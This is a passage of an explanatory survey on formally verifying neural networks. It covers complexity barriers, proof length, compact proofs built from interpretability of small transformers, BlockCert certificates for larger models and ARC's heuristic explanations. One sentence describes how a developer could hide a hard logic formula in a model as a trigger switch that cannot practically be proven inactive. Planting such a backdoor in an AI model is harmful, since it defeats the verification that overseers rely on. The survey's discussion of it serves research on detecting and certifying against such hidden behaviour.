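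3. A network also accepts fractions as inputs, so each input x needs a small gadget, d(x) = ½ − ReLU(½ − x) − ReLU(x − ½). For x between 0 and 1, this is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. Subtracting d(x) for every input inside the last ReLU penalises fractions.

The four contradictory demands from the first section ("x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y") show why the gadget is necessary. Without it, their network computes

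ReLU(1 − |x + y − 1| − |x − y|),

which is 0 whenever both inputs are 0 or 1, as it should be. But at x = y = ½ the output is 1, as if the formula had a solution. The gadget subtracts ½ for each input at that point, which brings the output back to 0.

The same thing happens for every formula without a solution. Rounding each coordinate of any input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that breaks some clause, so that clause has the value 0. Moving back to the original input raises that clause's value by at most the total distance moved, which is the amount the gadgets subtract. The other clauses contribute at most 1 each, so the input to the last ReLU is never positive.

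The network's maximum output is therefore 1 if the formula has a solution and 0 if it has none, so the property "the output never exceeds ½" holds exactly when the formula has no solution. The network for a formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses needs 1,601 ReLUs, fewer than the digit classifier for which Marabou produced proofs.

Katz and colleagues used a gadget with a small tolerance, but Sälzer and Lange found that it accepted every value between 0 and 1, so they replaced it. They also showed that the search remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is still NP-complete even if every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, because the number of sign patterns is then bounded too.

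### From hard search to long certificates

Deciding whether a network violates a property is NP-complete, so deciding whether it has the property is coNP-complete. *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* calls the second problem NP-complete too, a common shorthand that hides the difference between the two. The difference directly affects the length of certificates.

If every network with the property had a certificate of polynomial size that a checker could confirm in polynomial time, anyone could prove that a formula has no solution by translating it into a network and attaching the network's certificate. Every coNP problem can be translated into the problem of showing that a formula has no solution, so every coNP problem would also be in NP, and the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then every network with the property has such a certificate.

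How hard a proof is to find is a separate question from whether a short one exists. Even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot supply a short certificate if none exists. If P = NP, then NP = coNP too, because a fast algorithm that answers a question also answers its negation. But P and NP could differ even if NP = coNP. Every safe network would then have a short certificate, but finding it could still be infeasible.

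A certificate counts as short here if its size is polynomial in the size of the network, but it can still be too large to use. For a network with a billion parameters, a certificate whose size is the square of the parameter count would hold 10¹⁸ numbers. If NP ≠ coNP, then for every proof system there is an infinite collection of safe networks whose shortest certificates outgrow every polynomial. This would not mean that any particular network lacks a short certificate, because a checker could always have one true statement about that network built into its rules.

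Mathematicians have proved, without relying on any open conjecture, that some true statements have no short proof under weak sets of proof rules. A standard example is that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole. A counting argument proves this in a few lines, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, a simple rule behind many logic solvers, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n.

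### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness gives no estimate of how long a search must take. To get one, researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. ETH is the conjecture that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes, apart from a polynomial factor,

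2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

steps, and a machine-checked Lean proof confirms a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports an independent refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found without human input. Both algorithms also count the solutions.

The exponent now grows only slightly more slowly than n. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent equals n at 65,536 variables, so nothing is saved there, and it falls to half of n only at about 10⁷⁷ (2²⁵⁶) variables. OpenAI's actual algorithm helps only on even larger formulas, so it will not make any verifier faster. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

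The refutation removes the support for some published lower bounds on verification. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied a simple method that lists every region of the input space on which the network is linear. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each of its ℓ − 1 hidden layers, this takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps. They proved that if ETH holds, no algorithm does fundamentally better. The exponent must grow in proportion to d when the number of layers is fixed, and in proportion to ℓ when the number of inputs is fixed.

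These bounds covered several problems:

- general verification, and the special case of whether any input makes the output positive;
- whether the network can produce every possible output;
- approximating the network's maximum;
- computing its Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change;
- whether one zonotope lies inside another.

The proofs that ETH implies these bounds remain correct, but they no longer show that the bounds hold. The bounds may still be true, since nobody has derived a faster verification method from the new algorithms.

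Froese and colleagues also proved, without assuming ETH, that the problems about networks are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most of the problems are also W[1]-hard in d, the number of inputs, so it is unlikely that any algorithm's running time could be exponential only in d and polynomial in the network's size. This conclusion depends on a separate assumption in complexity theory. ETH implies that assumption, so the refutation of ETH removes one reason to believe it but does not show that it is false.

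The link between short certificates and NP = coNP does not depend on ETH. P versus NP is still open, and Computational Complexity advised readers in December 2026 not to expect AI to settle it soon. The refutation of ETH slightly improves what is known about certificate length. A checker can confirm that a formula has no solution by rerunning the new algorithm, so the number of checking steps no longer has to grow like 2^(cn) for any fixed c.

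### Networks applied repeatedly

Controllers apply the same network at every time step, with no fixed end. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that this repetition can make verification impossible, even for networks with only four neurons per layer. Their networks map four numbers between 0 and 1 to four numbers in the same range, which become the next input.

Such a network can simulate any computer program. Bournez and colleagues use a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. They store the tape as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. A tape that starts with the symbol 0 gives a number between ⅓ and ½, and one that starts with the symbol 1 gives a number between ⅚ and 1. The gap between these ranges allows a continuous function such as a ReLU network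 to read the first symbol. To remove that symbol, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit.

Verifiers check properties over whole boxes of inputs, and most points in a box do not represent a tape. Earlier constructions could not handle such points. In the new one, the fourth number is a flag that starts at 0, rises if the simulation reads an invalid digit, and never falls. The property can then exclude every trajectory in which the flag rises.

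The difficulty of finding a starting point that leads to a forbidden region depends on how the problem limits the number of steps:

- If the description of the problem has to be at least as long as the number of steps, the search is NP-complete, as for ordinary networks.
- If the limit is a number in ordinary digits, so that seven digits allow a million steps, the search is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the version of NP with exponentially long certificates.
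- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

A classical theorem shows that NEXP contains problems outside NP. Together with the NEXP result, this implies, without relying on any open conjecture, that some of these systems are safe but have no certificate whose size is polynomial in the description of the network and the limit, if the checker must also run in polynomial time.

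Without a limit on the number of steps, some safe systems have no certificate of any length. If a sound checker had a finite certificate for every safe system, a program could decide whether any system is safe by trying all certificates one by one while also testing whether a violation is possible within one step, two steps and so on. This contradicts undecidability. The same argument applies to the barrier functions described above, so in any format for writing and checking them, some safe systems will have none.

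The undecidability result assumes exact arithmetic on numbers with unlimited digits. A real controller that stores four 32-bit numbers has at most 2¹²⁸ states, so it must eventually repeat itself, and checking it is possible in principle. The networks in the result are also built for the proof rather than trained. Exactness only partly explains the difficulty. Bournez and colleagues show that the search is still NP-complete at six neurons per layer when the number of steps is fixed and small errors in the output are allowed. This holds for ReLU and for common smooth functions such as tanh and GELU.

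### Interval networks and AI safeguards

A different kind of limit applies to interval networks, which are pairs of networks trained so that one stays below a given network's output and the other stays above it. The gap between the two indicates how uncertain that output is. For certain classes of training data, an optimal pair exists, but no algorithm can compute it beyond a certain accuracy for every data set in the class. This theorem assumes that the algorithm reads the data only approximately, and arbitrarily small changes to the data can change the optimal pair substantially. The theorem concerns reconstruction problems, such as recovering a medical image from measurements, and one training objective. It does not rule out verifying that a pair already found encloses the network's output.

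The theorem in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) is narrower than the result announced in June 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute where Apostol Vassilev is a scientist. NIST said the proof shows that no finite set of safeguards can withstand all adversarial prompts. The paper assumes a policy that blocks infinitely many prompts, and a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and has a valid proof. For a blocked prompt x and a number n, the argument uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n bits".

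Suppose the checker accepted a proof of such a statement for some very large n. A short program could search through all blocked prompts and proofs until it found a proof that the checker accepts, and then print the prompt x that the proof is about. Apart from a fixed amount of code, the program only has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, so the program is much shorter than n bits. But it prints x, which contradicts the statement. The checker can therefore never confirm such a statement once n is large enough, although for each n the statement is true of all but finitely many blocked prompts. Gregory Chaitin published this form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem in 1974.

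The unprovable statement is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a safeguard fails to recognise it. The policy already blocks every prompt in the argument. A safeguard that allows only ten approved, harmless prompts is finite and blocks every harmful prompt, although it would make the model almost useless. NIST's broader claim therefore needs assumptions that the proof does not contain. Vassilev also gives a version for models with a limited prompt length, but in one of its two cases the supposedly unprovable statement is false, so a checker should reject it anyway.

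NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating safeguards and preparing to recover quickly. The many successful attacks on deployed models are a good reason to follow this advice, regardless of the theorem.

### Worst cases and trained networks

All these hardness results concern the worst case. Networks are not trained to encode difficult logic formulas, so trained networks might be much easier to certify than the worst case suggests. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that modern tools solve or closely approximate many practical cases of NP-complete problems, so NP-completeness is no longer a reason to give up.

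Worst-case estimates can be far higher than the work needed in practice. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so listing all their linear regions has a worst-case estimate of 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, steps, yet the best verifiers settled every problem in less than two minutes. Developers can also make networks easier to verify through certified training or the choice of architecture. For example, input-convex networks have weights restricted so that the output is a convex function of the input, and Froese and colleagues can compute one version of their Lipschitz constant in polynomial time.

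Results on the small vision transformers at VNN-COMP are less encouraging, since the winning verifier left more than a third of their properties unresolved. An unresolved property may have no short proof, or the verifier may have failed to find one. Most successes on image classifiers also cover only small changes to a single image, and a proof about all inputs may be far longer.

A simple architecture does not guarantee a short proof, since the hard cases include networks with one hidden layer and networks with four neurons per layer. Accepting a rough bound does not guarantee one either. The maximum output of the formula network above is either 1 or 0. When it is 0, an upper bound that is correct to within a factor of a thousand must also be 0, so a certificate for that bound would prove that the formula has no solution.

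Hard formulas need not be contrived. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random formulas with enough clauses per variable almost always have no solution and require exponentially long resolution proofs. A malicious developer could also hide a formula encoded in 1,601 neurons inside a large model and use it as a switch. Proving that the switch never turns on would then require proving that the formula has no solution.

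No theorem yet guarantees short certificates for trained networks, which differ from both random formulas and problems deliberately built to be hard. Trained networks might have short certificates if their good behaviour has a reason that a proof can use. The no-coincidence conjecture is a precise version of this idea. A verifier that splits cases neuron by neuron does not search for such a reason.

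## Shorter proofs from reverse-engineering a model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such reasons by trying to recover, from a network's weights, an algorithm that people can understand. Their explanations usually rest on plots and on experiments with sample inputs, so an explanation can be incomplete without anyone noticing. Gross and colleagues turned one explanation into proofs. They used the small transformers from the first section, which read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest.

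They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The team then worked out how one model works, designed 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151.

### How the model finds the largest number

The model has one attention layer and no ReLU neurons. For a sequence t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄, it gives each candidate answer c the score

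a₁V(t₁, c) + a₂V(t₂, c) + a₃V(t₃, c) + a₄V(t₄, c) + D(t₄, c)

and outputs the candidate with the highest score. The attention weights a₁ to a₄ are positive and add up to 1, and each aᵢ is proportional to e^S(t₄, tᵢ). S, V and D are tables of 64 by 64 numbers, which anyone can compute by multiplying the model's weight matrices. Two smaller tables add the effects of a number's position in the sequence.

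The tables follow a simple pattern:

- **Attention (S).** The entries hardly depend on the last number, t₄, but rise by about 1.24 each time tᵢ rises by 1. Each number therefore receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.
- **Copying (V).** A number that receives attention mostly raises its own score. The other entries in its row are about 21.7 lower on average. This fails for roughly the seven smallest numbers, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of those.
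- **Direct path (D) and positions.** These have little effect. Removing the positions from the attention scores leaves the average accuracy almost unchanged.

If the largest number is 40 and the next largest is a single 39, then 40 receives about 77% of the attention and wins easily. If the other three numbers are all 39, its share falls to 53%, and with the average figures above, 40 leads 39 by only about 1.5 points. Entries in the direct path have a size of about 2.5, so they could reverse the result, and a proof has to account for the small parts of the model too.

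### From an explanation to a proof

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that people prove once for all models of this architecture. It establishes that a certain program C computes a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights. The second part is the record of running C on a particular model. If C returns 0.95, the model is right on at least 95% of inputs. The theorem is short compared with the weights, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to run C.

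The explanation guides the choice of C, but the theorem holds even if the explanation is wrong. If the model does not work as described, C returns a bound that is low but still valid.

Interpretability researchers commonly test an explanation by ablation, replacing the parts of the model it omits with zeros or averages and checking whether the behaviour changes. A proof can't rely on this test, because the omitted parts might still cause errors on particular inputs. Gross and colleagues therefore set those parts to the worst values they could take, which they call pessimal ablation. For the positions, C finds the largest effect that the position tables allow and assumes that it always works against the right answer.

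The brute-force proof computes the model's exact accuracy by running it on all 17 million sequences, which takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

### Fewer cases to check

The next proof is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It uses the fact that the four numbers in a sequence contribute separately to the outcome. To compare the right answer's score with that of any wrong answer, the proof multiplies both scores by the sum of the four exponentials. This removes the fractions in the attention weights without changing which score is higher. The difference between the multiplied scores is then a sum with one term per number.

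Suppose the largest number and the last number contribute A to this difference, and the other two numbers, u and v, contribute g(u) and g(v). The wrong answer loses if A + g(u) + g(v) is negative. Since

A + g(u) + g(v) = ½[A + 2g(u)] + ½[A + 2g(v)],

it loses whenever it loses both on the sequence with u twice and on the sequence with v twice. For example, if the model is right on (12, 12, 50, 20) and on (30, 30, 50, 20), it must also be right on (12, 30, 50, 20). (Positions complicate this slightly, so the proof assumes the worst order.)

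C therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, which leaves fewer than 200,000 cases. The check takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%. The missing 4.6 percentage points come from sequences that most of the models get right but the proof cannot confirm. For instance, the proof can confirm (39, 12, 40, 5) only if the model is also right on (39, 39, 40, 5), which is harder.

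The remaining 100 strategies are sub-cubic, so they cannot check every combination of largest, last and third number. They treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst copying behaviour within it. They count any sequence that contains another number too close to the largest as an error. This substantially lowers the accuracy they can prove, because about 6% of all sequences contain a number one below their largest, and 23% contain a number one to four below it.

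Sub-cubic proofs also have to bound parts of the calculation separately, which can waste most of the available margin. The "mean+diff" trick recovers some of it. Suppose C needs a lower bound on f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can afford to go through only two variables at a time:

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x, y), depending on x | 0 or 1 | 10 or 11 |
| g(y, z), depending on z | 10 or 12 | 0 or 2 |

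The true minimum of the sum is 10, for either value of y. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 + 0 = 0, because f is smallest at y = 1 and g at y = 2. The trick splits g into its average over z, which is 11 for y = 1 and 1 for y = 2, and a deviation of −1 or +1. The sum of f and this average is at least 11 for both values of y, and the deviation is at least −1, so the full sum is at least 10. The trick works well when g depends strongly on y and only weakly on z, and the explanation of the model shows where this holds.

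A second trick concerns approximations of the tables. The attention table is close to a single pattern, in which attention rises with the size of the number, so C can use that pattern and bound the remaining error. Adding the same amount to every entry in a row doesn't change the attention weights, so C needs to bound only the differences within a row. If a row of errors is (150, 151), the difference is 1. Gross and colleagues found a way to bound these differences for a product of two matrices without multiplying them.

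| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| – without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Attention table approximated | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| – without the row trick | 2²² | 28.4% | 2¹² |
| Direct path approximated | 2²¹ | 63.3% | 2¹³ |
| – without the row trick | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |
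| Attention approximated, with a cheaper error bound | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

*Selected proofs for the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, averaged over 151 models, from Gross and colleagues. Operations and dimensions are rounded to powers of two.*

The bound of 0.0003% covers about 57 of the 17 million sequences. Adding the row trick raises it to 63.3% with about the same amount of computation. The approximations save little computation in a model this small, and approximating the attention table even takes slightly more operations than the plain sub-cubic proof. They would save much only in models with larger vocabularies and widths. Even 2²¹ operations is about 250 for each of the model's 8,320 parameters.

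The computation saved over brute force grows quickly with the length of the input. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models, some of which read 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4%, while the sub-cubic proof gave 56.1%.

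These proofs bound the model's accuracy on uniformly random sequences. Because they bound accuracy on each group of inputs separately, a user can reweight the groups for another distribution, although the resulting bound may be poor. The proofs treat the model as a function on exact real numbers, and accounting for rounding remains future work.

### How much a proof leaves unexplained

Gross and colleagues measure the understanding behind a proof by its unexplained dimensionality, the number of values the proof uses from the model without explanation. Brute force treats the model as a black box with 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, giving 64⁵ = 2³⁰ unexplained values. The cubic proof uses three tables of 64 × 64 entries and two position tables of 64 × 4, a total of 12,800, or about 2¹⁴. If an explanation reduces a table to one pattern, the proof needs only the few numbers that describe the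 pattern.

Shorter proofs tended to have fewer unexplained dimensions. Some of this correlation follows from the definitions, since a program that looks up fewer values has less to compute. Most of the range in the table also lies between the brute-force proof and the cubic proof.

Comparing different models under the same proof strategy gives more direct evidence that understanding matters. The attention table's main pattern is on average about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, but the ratio varies from model to model. Models with a higher ratio, which fit the explanation better, tended to have tighter bounds. For the strategies with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. Across strategies, however, those that use more of the explanation tend to give looser bounds, because they also make more approximations, each of which loses some accuracy.

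In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (AXRP, 2025), the host Daniel Filan distinguishes two reasons to do this work. Researchers might want proofs about networks for their own sake, or they might want to benchmark explanations by the length of the proof and the strength of its bound. Gross's summary, that proofs measure how far an explanation compresses the model, is closer to the second reason.

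A weak bound can therefore indicate a gap in the explanation. For example, Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof that handles copying. They still had to multiply out the whole table V, apparently because they did not know how the matrices behind it produce the copying.

### Why small errors add up

The attention table is the product of several weight matrices. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues tried to approximate each matrix by a single pattern before multiplying. The error in each matrix was small, but the proof had to cover the worst possible combination of errors. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound vacuous.

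A simple model of a deeper network shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that every layer has 1,024 neurons, and that each neuron passes 1/32 of its value to every neuron in the next layer, with a plus or minus sign chosen at random. Every neuron in the first layer has an error of 0.01, so each neuron in the next layer adds up 1,024 errors of size 0.01/32. If their signs are unrelated, most of them cancel and the typical total is still √1,024 × 0.01/32 = 0.01. If they all have the same sign, the total is 0.32. A proof that doesn't use any information about the signs has to assume the larger value at every layer. After four layers the typical error is still about 0.01, but the worst-case bound exceeds 10,000.

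A checker can avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, because the cancellations then appear in the result. But this makes the proof longer, and nonlinear layers such as ReLU prevent the checker from merging successive matrices into one. A short proof would need a short reason why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues speculate that often no such reason exists because the errors are "structureless", meaning that they behave like noise.

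A verifier can tighten loose interval bounds by splitting into more cases, but doing so here would defeat the purpose of the explanation, which was to avoid those extra cases.

### Modular addition

The transformers that find the largest number have no ReLU neurons, though most networks have many. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to a model with 512 ReLU neurons. The model reads two numbers a and b between 0 and 58 and outputs the remainder when a + b is divided by 59.

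Earlier researchers had found that such models represent numbers as angles, like hours on a clock with 59 hours. A model uses a few frequencies k, each a multiple of 2π/59, and scores each candidate answer c using terms of the form cos(k(a + b − c)). When c is the right answer, all these cosines equal 1. However, the researchers had to run the layer of ReLU neurons on every input to show what it contributes.

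Yip and colleagues found that the neurons carry out numerical integration. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase φ, a shift of the angle. Its effect on the output has almost exactly twice that phase, and the phases of the neurons for one frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up these neurons therefore approximates the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

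taken over a full circle. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve.

This bounds the error without running the layer on each input. After the team separates off a linear part, the curve's slope is at most 2, so within each rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these differences bounds the error for all values of a, b and c at once, in a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons.

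For the four frequencies of the main model, the proved limits on the relative error were between 48% and 70%, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. The limits are non-vacuous, which here means below 100%, but they are more than ten times the actual errors. The proof does not use the fact that too many rectangles in one place can compensate for too few next to it. The limits also cover only the integration step, so they do not establish how often the model is right.

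The team trained 150 more models. In 100 of the 151 total, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. For these 100, the actual errors were below 10% in 82% of the combinations of model and frequency, and the median proved limit for those combinations was 40%.

Yip and colleagues also found a part of the mechanism that earlier accounts had missed. In these models, the main terms carry an extra factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for some pairs of inputs. The right answer should have hardly any lead for those pairs, but the models still answer correctly. The researchers traced this to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, about twice the main one, which increases the right answer's lead where the main terms contribute little.

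### Group operations

A proof can also help decide between competing explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so each network has 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier papers had given different explanations of how such networks work.

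Wu and colleagues found a more complete pattern. In a network that follows it exactly, the score of a candidate answer z for inputs x and y depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x and y⁻¹ the one that undoes y. When z is the right answer, this combination leaves the objects as they are. The right answer's lead is then the same for every pair of inputs, so a single run of the network is enough to measure it.

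Trained networks follow the pattern only approximately. Wu and colleagues' checker receives the network and an advice string, written π, which contains the explanation. In this case π assigns each neuron its role in the pattern. The checker then proceeds as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the pattern exactly.
2. It runs the idealised network once to find the right answer's lead.
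3. For each pair of inputs, it bounds how far the scores of the real network can differ from those of the idealised one.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this difference. On these pairs, the real network must also be right.

The checker does not have to assume that π is correct. A false explanation produces an idealised network far from the real one, which makes the differences in step 3 large and the bound low.

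On 100 trained networks, checking took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The bound was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to 0% for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the pattern, for instance because they lacked some of the required neurons. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average bound was 91.7%.

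One of the earlier explanations groups the rearrangements into sets, called cosets, on which a neuron's response is nearly constant. A checker based on this explanation proved 0% for every network. The paper that proposed the explanation supported it by altering parts of a network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network they knew the explanation could not fit, and saw effects in the same direction. Such experiments therefore do little to confirm an explanation, though they can count against it.

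A high bound is stronger evidence for an explanation than a bound of 0% is against one, because a low bound can result from how the explanation was translated into a checker. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their checker may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions about the cosets. The coset explanation describes real features of the networks, and the new pattern accounts for those features.

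### BlockCert

Andric tested BlockCert on far larger language models, namely GPT-2 small, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama and the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. BlockCert's certificates compare copies of a model's blocks with the originals on a fixed set of prompts. Blocks are the repeated units of a transformer, and each contains an attention layer and a layer of neurons.

The copies contain the original weights unchanged, so they do not explain or compress anything. The differences arise only because two programs do the same calculation slightly differently. A block passes if at least 94% of the recorded tokens come out within a small tolerance and replacing the block leaves at least 90% of the model's prediction error essentially unaffected.

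These measurements hold only for the recorded prompts. For TinyLlama, the larger set had ten prompts totalling 251 tokens. The copy assembled from all 22 blocks predicted this text as well as the original, to within rounding. Andric compared five blocks on the default set of four prompts and on the larger set, and found similar errors. The certificates contain cryptographic fingerprints of the weights and data, so a checker can confirm that it is replaying the same experiment.

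One part of BlockCert is a theorem about all inputs, which Andric proved in Lean. Suppose that the copy of block i is never off by more than εᵢ, and that block i never enlarges a difference between two inputs by more than a factor Lᵢ. Then the whole copy of a model with blocks 0 to n is never off by more than

ε₀L₁L₂…Lₙ + ε₁L₂…Lₙ + … + εₙ.

The theorem is correct, but BlockCert does not establish that the theorem's conditions hold. It measures each εᵢ only on the recorded prompts. For the factors Lᵢ, Andric combined limits calculated from the attention weights with limits from a verifier for the neurons, and the verifier's limits hold only within a small region of inputs.

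Even if the conditions held everywhere, the bound would be useless. For the five blocks Andric analysed this way, the factors were between 160,000 and 600,000. If every block in TinyLlama had a factor of 200,000, an error of 0.002 in the first block could grow to more than 10¹⁰⁸ by the last, whereas the largest difference Andric observed was about 2. The same compounding of worst cases limited Gross and colleagues, and it is far more severe with 22 blocks.

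Andric also uses the format to document changes to a model. Reducing the output of one layer of neurons in TinyLlama to a third raised the number of harmful requests the model refused from 0 to 3 out of 12, while it still answered all 12 harmless ones. A program judged the answers by looking for typical phrases. The certificate for this change covers only those 24 requests.

### Attempts to reach larger models

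Certified training changes a network to make a verifier's bounds tight. Developers could similarly reduce structureless errors by working out an explanation of a network and then training the network further to fit it more closely, which would leave smaller errors to bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation in order to scale up these proofs, but gives no results from it. As with certified training, any resulting proof would apply to the altered network, and the additional training might reduce accuracy somewhat.

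Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate such proofs highly as a test of explanations, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. They also say that obtaining non-vacuous bounds for much larger models is an open problem. The bound for the modular addition models covers only one layer, and these models have roughly 200,000 parameters, about 25 times as many as the transformers that find the largest of four numbers. For GPT-2, the guaranteed bounds described earlier cover only where the attention goes.

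Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, is developing such estimates from mathematical explanations of a network.

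## Estimates from explanations instead of proofs

ARC doubts that anyone will prove useful guarantees about large networks, however well people understand them. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proof is too strict a standard. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error that the proof must bound in the worst case. ARC proposes giving up the guarantee and calculating a best estimate from an explanation of the network.

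### Presuming that there is no structure

The digit 0 appears 99,959 times in the first million decimals of π, about as often as it would in a random sequence. Mathematicians expect its share to approach 1/10 as more digits are counted, but ARC lists this among the statements that seem infeasible to prove. The digits appear to have no pattern, and a proof would have to rule out every pattern that could make 0 more or less common.

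An estimate of 1/10 is easy to justify, though, because there are ten digits and nobody has given a reason to favour any of them. If somebody discovered that 0 becomes rarer after a certain point, the estimate would change. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation. It describes the structure found so far and treats everything else as unstructured.

The usual default is the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out to formalise in 2022. For any two quantities X and Y,

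E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance Cov(X, Y) measures how far the two vary together. A proof about E[XY] needs a limit on the covariance. A heuristic estimate sets it to zero until somebody gives a reason why it should be something else.

Interpretability researchers already reason this way. In one image classifier, a neuron that responds to curves feeds into a later one that does too, and the weights between them suggest that the first helps activate the second. A proof would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the effect. Researchers presume that there is no such neuron unless someone finds one.

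The presumption also avoids the rapid growth in error bounds described in the previous section. In the example with 1,024 neurons per layer, presuming that the signs of the errors are unrelated gives an estimate of 0.01, the typical value, instead of a bound above 10,000.

Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the transformer that picks the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, its estimates came much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved lower bounds did. The cubic proof guaranteed 95.3% on average for models that are right 99.92% of the time. Unlike a proved lower bound, however, the estimate can exceed the true accuracy.

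### Surprise accounting

Gross and colleagues judged a proof by its length and by how tight its bound was, two quantities with different units. For heuristic explanations, ARC measures both in bits and adds them up:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences included in the explanation without a reason, at one bit per yes-or-no choice. The second term is −log₂ p, where p is the probability, given only the explanation, that the behaviour would occur by chance.

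ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs, each true or false. The top half combines the inputs through a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. The bottom half is a second tree on the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate joins the two halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

- **No explanation.** Each of the 256 outputs could have been true or false, so the surprise is 256 bits.
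- **The final gate.** An OR gate outputs "true" for three of its four input combinations. If each output is true with probability ¾, the surprise of the behaviour is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. One more bit pays for the observation that the gate is OR and not AND, which makes about 107.
- **The NOT gates.** Where the eight inputs enter, a NOT gate always appears in exactly one of the two halves. Everywhere else, the halves have NOT gates in the same places. These 15 coincidences cost 15 bits. They make the halves disagree slightly more often, which raises the probability of "true" from 0.75 to 0.78, and the total hardly changes.
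- **The AND and OR gates.** Wherever the top half has AND, the bottom half has OR, and the reverse. This costs another 7 bits. It follows that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, just as "not a or not b" is the negation of "a and b". One of the halves is therefore always true, and so is the output. No surprise remains in the behaviour, and the total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

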